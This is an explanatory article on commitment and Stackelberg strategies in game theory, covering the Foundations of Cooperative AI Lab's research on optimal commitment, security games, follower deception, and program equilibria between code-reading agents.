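# Commitment and Stackelberg strategies in the research of Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

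## What commitment means in game theory and why FOCAL studies it

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, a commitment is a binding choice of strategy that one player makes before another acts and that the other can see. Giving up the freedom to change strategy can benefit the player who commits, because the other player then has to respond to that commitment. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has worked on commitment with various coauthors since 2006. Since 2022 he has led the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its members study how AI agents, programs that make decisions on someone's behalf, can avoid outcomes that are bad for all of them.

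### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number, and a higher number means a result the player likes better. With two players all of this fits into a table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet lists the row player's payoff and then the column player's. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the paper that sets out the lab's research agenda, give it these payoffs:

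| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. Defecting is the row player's best response to either choice, so game theorists call it dominant. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

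Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own strategy. If one player switches to cooperation while the other still defects, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting.

So far each strategy has been a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, whatever pair of actions the two players choose, at least one of them would have done better with a different action, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability one third. When players mix, they evaluate strategies by expected payoff, which is the average of the payoffs from the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

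### What makes a choice a commitment

According to Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, commitment requires that the player who commits, called the leader, cannot backtrack, and that the other player, the follower, sees what the leader has committed to before moving.

Stackelberg strategies are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. In the standard example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces the amount that is best given the other's amount. If one firm instead fixes a higher output first and the rival sees this, the rival earns most by producing less than before, because the market already has plenty of supply. The first firm then gets a larger market share and a larger profit than if both had chosen at the same time.

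Merely announcing the high output would not work. If the rival believed the announcement and cut back, the first firm would do better to produce less than it had announced, because its high output lowers the price of everything it sells. The rival can anticipate this, so it ignores the announcement and produces its usual amount. Conitzer makes the same point with a small game in which the leader gains one unit by breaking her word, whatever the follower does. A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same defect, since breaking it raises the player's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects. For a commitment to be credible, others must have good reason to believe that the player cannot withdraw it.

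The requirement that the follower sees the commitment matters just as much, and in practice he may see only part of it. Conitzer takes up this case in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), where the motivating examples are airport security and patrols. A defender has to choose every day where to put her guards. An attacker can watch for a long time before he does anything, so the defender can build a reputation for a certain pattern of guarding, and that reputation serves as her commitment. But she can only get a reputation for things the attacker is able to observe. Conitzer works this through with the following game, in which the row player is the leader:

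| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the players move simultaneously, the row player plays a, her best response to either column. The column player therefore plays B, and she gets 2. If she can visibly commit to b, he prefers A, and she gets 6. Now suppose he can see whether she plays from the pair a and b or from the pair c and d, but not which row she plays within the pair. Committing to b no longer works, because he knows she would secretly play a to get 7 instead of 6. She can still commit to how often she plays from each pair. Her best option is to play a half the time and d half the time, while he splits evenly between his two columns. Against that even split, c and d give her the same payoff, so she has no reason to secretly switch from d to c either. Her expected payoff is 3.5, which is better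 than 2 but well below 6.

Not every commitment is a good idea. A Rock-Paper-Scissors player who commits to Rock and tells the opponent so will lose. Choosing what to commit to is a separate problem, which a computer can solve efficiently for two-player games given as a table.

### Unilateral or multilateral, unconditional or conditional

Commitment entered the AI literature on cooperation largely as a remedy for failures to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey mostly by researchers at DeepMind, borrows from social science the idea of a commitment problem, which is the inability to make credible threats or promises. Cooperation often fails because the parties know too little about each other, but it can also fail when they have full information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players know all the payoffs, and each still does better by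 defecting, however much they talk beforehand.

A way out requires a commitment device, which compels a player to do what it committed to. Dafoe and colleagues call a device "soft" if it changes the player's incentives, as a penalty for breaking a contract does, and "hard" if it removes options. Their example of a hard device is an invading force burning its own boats so that it can no longer retreat.

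They then draw two independent distinctions. A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only with the consent of several agents, as a legal contract does. It is unconditional if it fixes an action, and conditional if the action depends on what others do or on some event. A large firm that adopts a technical standard in the hope that others will follow makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. Such commitments are the easiest to make, since they often require only an action that is hard to reverse.

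Committing to a single action does not help a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the row player binds herself to cooperate, the column player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, so he defects and she gets 0. If she binds herself to defect, he defects too, and she gets 1, as she would have without committing. But suppose she binds herself to cooperate if and only if he does. He then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates, and both get 3. The rule has to be binding because, once he has cooperated, she could get 4 by breaking it.

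Conditional commitments are much harder to set up. Dafoe and colleagues suggest this is probably because the player has to bind itself to more complicated behaviour. It must also be able to find out what the other side does. One of their examples is a self-driving car that wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car may make room, but only if the first commits to moving on and not staying in the lane. Human drivers have few ways to guarantee this.

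Conditional commitments can blur the line between unilateral commitments and multilateral ones. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, some US states have each promised to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Each state joins on its own, but once enough have joined, the result is the same as if they had all committed together unconditionally.

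A rule that rewards cooperation has the same form as one that punishes refusal, so whoever can make credible promises can usually make credible threats too. Dafoe and colleagues list this among the dangers of their own programme, because some capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce.

### Code as a commitment device

People can read each other's intentions only in part, from tone of voice and facial expression, so they also rely on costlier tools such as contracts, treaties and audits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, contrasts this with computer programs, which can be fully transparent to one another.

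Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, his doctoral supervisor at Carnegie Mellon, had already noted in 2006 that deployed code is itself a commitment device, provided that one can show it will not be changed. They made the remark in passing in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*, which began this line of work and is about algorithms for finding good commitments. Other researchers had by then already described programs that base their choice on the opponent's code. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the simplest of these, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, to work from the 1980s.

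If the other party can read the program, he can see what it would do before he moves, but not whether its owner can withdraw it. Publishing source code does not prove that the same code is running or that the owner will not replace it an hour later. If the program is a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, someone can have a full copy on his own computer and still be unable to predict what it will do. Dafoe and colleagues point to trusted hardware, cryptographic protocols and "smart contracts" (agreements that a program carries out automatically) as ways of delegating a commitment to a machine, in some cases without any central authority to enforce it.

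When the proviso holds, code is well suited to the commitments that people find hardest to make. A program can express "cooperate if and only if the other cooperates" in a few lines, although two programs with this rule have to avoid waiting for each other forever.

### FOCAL and its agenda

In February 2022 Carnegie Mellon announced that Conitzer, then a professor at Duke University, would return that autumn to the department where he had earned his doctorate and lead the new lab. According to the announcement, *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research in Basel, later renamed Polaris Ventures, gave the lab $3 million, and the Cooperative AI Foundation in London gave $500,000. This was the Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant. The foundation described the lab's goal as creating foundations of game theory suited to advanced, autonomous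 AI agents, "with a focus on achieving cooperation".

The worry behind this is what happens when such agents meet. Conitzer (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk with the same title as the agenda paper, described two Amazon sellers who both let an algorithm price a book about flies. One algorithm set its price at about 0.99 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by roughly a quarter, and they reached about $24 million before someone stepped in. That did little harm, but the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading played a major part and the Dow Jones index briefly lost about 9%, was more serious.

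Giving every agent good goals does not remove the problem, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two agents each supply one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, both get 9, but an agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10. The other would then do best to drop to 5, for 9 instead of the 8 it would get by matching, and the undercutting continues from there. The only equilibrium is quality 0 from both, which gives each agent a payoff of 2 and makes the service worthless, even though both agents want nearly the same thing as the people they serve.

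Current AI systems do fall into such traps. Tewolde, a doctoral student who works with Conitzer, reports in the September 2026 post *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that recent language models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they reason at length before answering.

Commitment is one of several remedies that FOCAL studies, and it is less prominent in the programme than Conitzer's earlier work might suggest. Conitzer lists five research directions on the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer* page. One is "open-source game theory and multilateral commitments". Open-source game theory studies games between programs that can read each other's code. The other four directions are the design of preferences, beliefs and identities for AI, multi-agent learning, the decision-theoretic foundations of game theory, and the beliefs of an agent that does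 not know which of several copies it is.

The 2023 agenda paper begins with the usual explanation for why people cooperate, which is that they play repeated games, where whoever defects today has to expect retaliation tomorrow. Conitzer and Oesterheld find this insufficient, partly because some games are not repeated ("A nuclear war is fought only once"). The paper then discusses commitment in two places, under other names.

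One is disarmament. A player may give up options if the other side gives something up in return, even though having more options does not generally hurt. In the disarmament games that Yuan Deng and Conitzer introduced in 2017, players take turns removing some of their own actions, and each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step. Each step is thus a small commitment that is visible and irreversible. The steps must be ordered so that nobody ever gains by stopping halfway. Such an order does not always exist, and deciding whether a given game has one is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all cases. If the players can also rule out mixed strategies, however, they can always reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this condition is more natural for AI than for people, since two parties could take turns adding lines of code that block certain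 mixed strategies.

The other place is the section on agents that read each other's code, where a program's action can depend on the text of its opponent's program.

The lab's more recent work focuses more on binding agreements. Tewolde and his colleagues compare four mechanisms in experiments with language models. Two are repetition and reputation. The other two are contracts, under which agents compensate one another depending on what they do, and mediators, third parties that agents can let decide for them.

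## The best strategy to commit to, and how to compute it

The 2006 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm illustrates the value of commitment with this game, in which the row player is the leader:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader plays Top, which gives her one more than Bottom in either column. The follower expects this and plays Left, so she gets 2. If she can commit to Bottom, he does better with Right, and she gets 3. Committing to a mixed strategy is better still. If she commits to playing each row half the time, Left and Right both give the follower an expected payoff of 0.5, and if he plays Right, she gets the average of 4 and 3, which is 3.5.

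The leader's extra half unit comes from the follower, who gets 1 when she commits to Bottom but only 0.5 when she mixes. Their payoffs add up to 4 either way. The best commitment is defined only by the leader's payoff, so it may not be good for anyone else.

Let x be a mixed strategy of the leader, and let u_L(x, j) and u_F(x, j) be the expected payoffs of the leader and follower when the follower responds with column j. The follower's best responses to x are the columns that maximize u_F(x, j), and if there are several, he plays one that gives the leader the highest payoff. A Stackelberg strategy is an x that maximizes the leader's resulting payoff. The follower never needs to randomize, because the leader's distribution is already fixed when he moves.

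The definition breaks ties in the leader's favor by letting her pick among the follower's best responses. In the example, the follower is indifferent when she plays each row half the time, and if he chose Left she would get 1.5 instead of 3.5. She can remove his indifference by playing Top 49% of the time and Bottom 51%. He then strictly prefers Right, and she gets 3.49. Playing Top 49.9% of the time gives her 3.499. If ties were broken against her, she could get as close to 3.5 as she liked but never reach it, so no strategy would be best. Breaking ties in her favor ensures that a best strategy exists, and she can usually get as close to its payoff as she wants without relying on ties.

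Committing to a distribution also differs from choosing a commitment at random. If the leader flips a coin and shows the follower the result, the follower plays Left after Top and Right after Bottom. She then gets 2 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 she gets by committing to Bottom. To get 3.5, she needs him to know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. The attacker who has long watched an airport is in roughly this position, because he knows the pattern of guarding but not where the guards will be today. A program whose code is public can create the same situation if it keeps its random draw hidden until the other side has moved.

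### One linear program per response

The leader has infinitely many mixed strategies, so Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm goes through the follower's actions instead. For each action, it finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make that action a best response for the follower. It then keeps the strategy that gives the leader the highest expected utility.

Each step is a linear program, a problem in which one maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The variables are the probabilities pᵢ that the leader gives to her rows. For a follower action j, the program is:

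```
maximize    Σᵢ pᵢ · u_L(i, j)
subject to  Σᵢ pᵢ · u_F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · u_F(i, k)   for every column k
            Σᵢ pᵢ = 1,  and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i
```

The first constraint ensures that the follower has no better response than j. In the example, let p be the probability of Top. Left gives the follower p, and Right gives him 1 − p.

- For Left, the program maximizes 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p, subject to p ≥ 1 − p. The solution is p = 1, with a payoff of 2.
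- For Right, it maximizes 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, subject to 1 − p ≥ p. The solution is p = 1/2, with a payoff of 3.5.

The second value is higher, so the Stackelberg strategy is to play each row half the time. In larger games, some of the programs may have no solution because no leader strategy makes that program's action optimal for the follower, but at least one program always has a solution.

Algorithms exist that solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There is only one program per follower action, so the whole method is efficient too. This stops being true when the setting becomes richer. Conitzer and Sandholm also studied Bayesian games, in which a player can have private information about payoffs, called its type, and the others know only how likely each type is. Their results for mixed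 commitment are:

| Setting | Finding the best mixed strategy to commit to |
|---|---|
| Two players, no private information | Polynomial: one linear program per follower action |
| Three players who commit in turn | NP-hard |
| Two players, only the leader has several types | Polynomial: one linear program per follower action |
| Two players, only the follower has several types | NP-hard |

The last two rows differ because the leader has to anticipate more combinations of responses when the follower has several possible types. A follower with one type has one response to a given commitment, and the algorithm can check each possible response in turn. If he has ten possible types and five actions, each type may respond differently to the same commitment, which makes 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million.

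As far as anyone knows, finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is harder than finding a Stackelberg strategy. The Nash problem is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, and Conitzer notes that computer scientists generally give up on finding an efficient algorithm after such a result. Finding a good equilibrium, such as one in which the players' payoffs add up to more than some threshold, is NP-complete. When a game has several equilibria, each player also has to guess which one the other has in mind. A Stackelberg leader avoids this problem because her best achievable payoff is a single number.

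### Commitment compared with equilibrium play

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. She can commit to her own strategy from the equilibrium she likes best. Every action the follower plays with positive probability in that equilibrium is a best response to her strategy. Since he chooses the best response that gives her the most, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. Some other commitment may give her more.

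The argument fails if she can commit only to pure strategies, because her equilibrium strategy may be mixed. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, any single action loses once the follower sees it, but a leader who commits to the equilibrium mix does as well as she would without commitment. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that announcing the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

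Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, found a stronger comparison by merging the separate linear programs into one. The merged program has a variable p(i, j) for every cell of the table:

```
maximize    Σ p(i, j) · u_L(i, j)   over all cells
subject to  Σᵢ p(i, j) · u_F(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ p(i, j) · u_F(i, k)   for all columns j and k
            Σ p(i, j) = 1,  and p(i, j) ≥ 0 for every cell
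```

One can read this as a more general kind of commitment. The leader draws a cell at random from a distribution she has announced, recommends the column to the follower, and plays the row herself. The constraints ensure that he wants to follow each recommendation.

This is nearly the definition of a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a neutral mediator draws the cell and tells each player only their own part of it, and both players must want to follow the advice. Adding constraints to the program above so that the leader must also want to follow the advice gives a program for her best correlated equilibrium. Extra constraints can never raise a maximum, so optimal commitment gives her at least as much as any correlated equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir had already proved this in another way.

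With two players, the recommendations are unnecessary. If the leader sometimes recommends Left and sometimes Right, one of the two gives her an average payoff at least as high as the other. She can make that recommendation every time and play the rows with the probabilities that went with it, and the follower still has the same reasons to obey. A recommendation that never varies carries no information, so this is equivalent to committing to a mixed strategy.

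With three players, recommendations can matter. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the players are the manager of a wildlife refuge, a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places, A or B. The lion can go to A, B or a hiding place, and gets 0 if he meets a human and 1 otherwise. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying home and 0 for going out without finding him. The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is in the other open place and 0 if the lion hides.

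The manager's best plan is to flip a coin to choose whether she goes to A or B, tell the lion to go to the other place, and tell the photographer to stay home. The lion is then safe, and the photographer knows only that the lion is equally likely to be at A or B, so going out is worth 1 on average, no more than staying home. The manager gets 1 every time. Without recommendations she can get at most 1/2. If she randomizes between A and B, the lion hides because she might be at either place. If she commits to A, the lion can safely use B only if the photographer stays away, and the photographer stays away only if the lion is there no more than half the time. The plan works only because the manager is bound to it, since once she has sent the lion to B, she would rather go there too.

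Allowing recommendations also makes the computation easier. The merged program extends to any number of players and can still be solved in polynomial time, while finding the best mixed commitment is NP-hard with three players. With two players, the only gain is speed. The merged program was usually much faster than the separate ones in tests on games with 50 actions per player, but preliminary experiments suggested that it performed less well on larger games.

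### Is a commitment only a different game?

Commitment can be modeled as a different game, in which the leader moves first and the follower sees her move, and solved by standard methods. A game theorist might therefore object that it needs no concept of its own. Conitzer grants that this approach is correct, and for pure commitment it is also convenient. One draws a tree with a branch for each of the leader's actions, works out the follower's reply at the end of each branch, and picks the branch that is best for the leader.

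For mixed commitment, however, the tree has infinitely many branches, one for each distribution. Rounding the probabilities does not help much, since a leader with ten actions who uses only whole percentages still has more than four trillion strategies. The efficient algorithm works on the original table, and someone who looked only at the tree would have little reason to suspect that such an algorithm exists. The tree also obscures comparisons with Nash and correlated equilibrium, because they become comparisons between two different games instead of two solutions of the same game. Conitzer argues for keeping both views. The algorithm is the best reason to keep the table, and he thinks the tree may give the clearest justification for why players would behave this way.

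### When the follower may not see the commitment

In practice, the follower may not see the leader's strategy. An attacker might strike without first studying the guards, and undercover officers are hard to observe. In the example at the start of this section, the leader would then do worse by mixing. If she plays each row half the time and the follower, having seen nothing, expects Top and plays Left, she gets 1.5, less than the 2 she would have had from Top.

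In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin, Conitzer and colleagues (2011) studied when a defender runs this risk. In a security game, a defender assigns resources such as guards to targets, and an attacker picks one target. If the attacked target is covered, the defender does better and the attacker does worse than if it were uncovered. The question mattered in practice because software based on Stackelberg games was already helping police at Los Angeles International Airport place checkpoints and dog patrols, and helping the US Federal Air Marshals Service assign marshals to flights.

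The paper's main result is that if any resource able to cover a set of targets could also cover any subset of them, then every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Such a strategy is therefore a sound choice whether or not the attacker can observe it. The defender also doesn't need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind, because in these games any of her equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of his.

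The airport satisfies the condition, since each checkpoint or patrol covers one target. The air marshals do not, since they have to fly complete tours. In principle a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but the attacker would have to believe that the marshal would sit through a hijacking. A small game shows what can go wrong. The defender has one guard, who can cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together:

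| Target attacked | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. If she visibly covers the first pair half the time, targets 1 and 2 are both worth 3.5 to the attacker. He breaks the tie in her favor by attacking target 1, and she gets 9.5. If he cannot see her strategy, this is no longer an equilibrium. He never attacks targets 3 and 4, so she has no reason to guard them and always covers the first pair. He then prefers target 2, and she gets −2.

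Such cases seem to be rare when the attacker can hit only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack, the Stackelberg strategy failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible schedules grew. When the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, the Stackelberg strategy often failed to be an equilibrium strategy. The overlap between the two kinds of strategy therefore depends on the structure of security games, and the two-by-two game shows that it does not extend to games in general.

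### When the leader has to learn the follower's payoffs

The linear programs require the follower's payoffs, which the leader may not know. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) shows how she can find the best commitment by trying out strategies and observing the follower's responses. The follower's expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so the space of the leader's mixed strategies divides into regions with flat boundaries, one region for each response. She needs to learn only these boundaries, not the payoffs themselves.

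In the two-by-two game, the space is a line from never playing Top to always playing it. If the leader plays Top three quarters of the time, the follower responds with Left, and if she plays it a quarter of the time, he responds with Right. The boundary lies between these two points, and each trial at the midpoint halves the remaining interval. With more actions, the algorithm first samples random strategies until it has a point in every region that is not too small. It then searches along lines between points to locate the boundaries, and finally solves the linear programs. For a leader with d actions and a follower with k, the algorithm needs on the order of Fk log k + dk²L trials, where 1/F is the size of the smallest region that counts and L measures how precisely the leader has to locate the boundaries.

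All this assumes that the follower responds honestly. Letchford and colleagues ensured this by assuming either that a new follower arrives in every round or that the follower cares only about the current round. A follower who thinks ahead can do better by lying. In the two-by-two game, he could play Left whenever Top has any noticeable probability. The leader would conclude that he plays Right only if she commits to Bottom, so she would do that. She would get 3 instead of 3.5, and he would get 1 instead of 0.5.

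In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved that the follower, by imitating one with different payoffs, can steer the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself against an opponent who only wants to hurt her. He does this by responding as harmfully as possible to every strategy except the one he wants her to choose. He can compute the best payoffs to imitate in polynomial time. In the two-by-two game her maximin value is 2, so the lie can take away at most her whole gain from commitment.

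The damage can be much greater in other games. In one of the paper's examples, the leader gets 1 if she plays Top and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets a fixed amount, say 0.1, for playing Right. If he plays Left, he gets 0 against Top and 1 against Bottom. If he is honest, she plays Top 90% of the time, he plays Left, and she gets 0.9 to his 0.1. If he behaves as though Right were worth 0.99 to him, she has to play Bottom 99% of the time to keep him on Left, so she gets 0.01 and he gets 0.99.

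The follower can tell these lies without knowing the leader's payoffs in advance. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that he can learn enough about them by reporting various false payoffs and observing how she commits against each. The number of reports grows only polynomially, although the result assumes that he can check whether a particular outcome is among her optimal ones when several tie. The leader must also treat each report as coming from a new person, which is easy to arrange on an online platform where anyone can open many accounts. The follower can therefore fake the condition that protected Letchford and colleagues' learner, that each round brings a new follower.

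A leader who expects deception can limit her losses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proposes policies that do so, but finding the best one is intractable, whereas her problem is easy when the follower is honest. The follower may also make honest mistakes. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let him choose any response whose payoff is within a small amount δ of the best, and assume that he picks the one worst for the leader. In the two-by-two game with δ = 0.1, she can protect herself by playing Top 45% of the time, which gives her 3.45. In this game and most others, a small δ lowers her payoff only slightly. But computing the best protected strategy is NP-hard, even approximately.

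The players' patience may matter more than computation. The follower in Chen and colleagues' paper is free to experiment because the leader simply optimizes against whatever he reports. They cite work by Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) on the opposite case, in which the leader is more patient. If the follower values future rounds less than the leader does, she can learn in a way that makes it in his interest to respond honestly.

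## Commitments that depend on the other agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, committing to a mixed strategy helps the leader no more than committing to a single action. Suppose she defects with probability x and the follower with probability y. With the payoffs used so far (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 and 0 if only one defects), her expected payoff is 3 + x − 3y and his is 3 + y − 3x. Whatever x she commits to, he gains by raising y, so he always defects. Her payoff is then x, so she does best by committing to defect, and both get 1.

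To get more, she needs a conditional commitment, such as cooperating if and only if he does.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study such commitments with program games. Each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other player's program and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection and gets at most 1.

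This equilibrium is fragile because renaming a single variable can break it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that two communities that write slightly different versions of the program will defect on each other, although both want to cooperate. In practice, one should expect the code to differ. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI, each with code specific to its own causes.

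A more robust program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then one can prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" meets this condition and is therefore provable.

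Proofs are of little use against a large neural network because one can prove hardly anything about its behavior. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by writing each agent's strategy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly revises its own agent's code in response. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together.

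### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019, the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

If ε = 0.01, each program has a 1% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulates the other, which does the same. This chain of simulations ends when a program cooperates outright, which takes 1/ε = 100 program calls on average. Each earlier program then copies the action of the one it simulated, so cooperation carries back to the start. If an opponent always defects, the program cooperates with it only 1% of the time, so the opponent gets 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

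Occasional defection does not benefit the opponent either. If the opponent defects at random with probability q, the FairBot defects with probability (1 − ε)q, and the opponent gets 3 + q − 3(1 − ε)q. This falls as q rises if ε is below 2/3. A designer can therefore save computing time by choosing a much larger ε. With ε = 1/2, constant defection yields 2.5, still less than the 3 from constant cooperation, and the chain ends after two calls on average.

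Unlike the program that looks for an exact copy, the FairBot treats any two programs the same if they act the same. It also works against a neural network, because it only has to run the opponent, not analyze it.

Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that programs that compare text can sustain a wide range of outcomes in games beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players must be able to produce the payoffs with independent strategies, and each must get at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. Results of this kind are called folk theorems. Oesterheld's simulation-based program can sustain far fewer of these outcomes, partly because it does not extend to three players. With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and with ε = 0.01 the process would have only about a 1% chance of ever ending.

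Cooper and colleagues solve this with a random sequence that all programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and uses this count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates all the programs at earlier positions, giving them the same sequence with the beginning removed, and responds to what they did. No program can distinguish a real run from a simulation, just as a player in a repeated game may not know which round is the last. With shared randomness, these programs can sustain any payoffs that the players can jointly produce, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it to. The running time stays manageable if the programs store results instead of recomputing them.

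Without shared randomness, the result no longer holds in general. The paper's example has three pirates with 30 gold pieces:

- If all cooperate, each gets 10.
- A pirate who defects usually gets 14, and a cooperating pirate then gets nothing.
- If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces a split of 9 each, whatever the third does.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs can each detect this and respond three quarters of the time, but they do so independently, so they often fail to hire the lawyer together. However they punish, the first pirate averages more than 10.6 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that uses the others only by simulating them can make cooperating with certainty an equilibrium here. The folk theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects of the players' actions,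 as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. For other games, nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness.

### One agent simulates the other

Simulation can also help when only one agent can simulate the other, because that agent can then see the other's strategy. In a trust game, a sender can give 10 to a recipient. The money is tripled, so she receives 30 and can then return 15 or nothing. Once she has the money, she gains nothing by returning any. The sender foresees this and keeps his 10, although both would have been better off if he had given it and she had returned 15.

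If the sender can see the receiver's strategy in advance, she becomes a Stackelberg leader. If she commits to returning 15 for certain, he makes a profit of 5 and she keeps 15. She can do better by randomizing if he sees only her probabilities and not the outcome. If she returns 15 with probability 2/3, he expects to get back 10 and just breaks even. If he still gives, she expects to keep 30 − 10 = 20. This is her best mixed commitment, and it leaves him with no expected profit.

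She cannot do this if the simulation reveals the action she will actually take. He then gives her money only when he sees that she will return it, so keeping it with any probability only loses her business.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies simulation that reveals the other player's action at a cost. Suppose simulating the recipient costs the sender 1 in the trust game. If she always returned the money, he would give without simulating, and she would then do better to keep everything. In the equilibrium where they trade, she returns the money 90% of the time, and he simulates half the time and gives blindly otherwise. Neither gains by switching, because each player's two options earn the same on average. He earns 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5 by giving blindly and 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 by simulating. She gets 15 by returning the money, and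 if she keeps it, she gets 30 in the half of cases where he gives blindly and nothing when he simulates.

If the cost falls to 0.5, she returns the money more often, 95% of the time, while he still simulates half the time. The old equilibrium, in which he keeps his money and does not simulate, remains.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar improvement is available whenever a visible commitment to a single action by the simulated player would make both players better off than any equilibrium of the original game. Simulation has to be cheap enough, and a technical condition on ties must hold. In other games, simulation can do harm. The simulating player can even lose when simulation is free and voluntary, as in this game, where the row player can simulate the column player:

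| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

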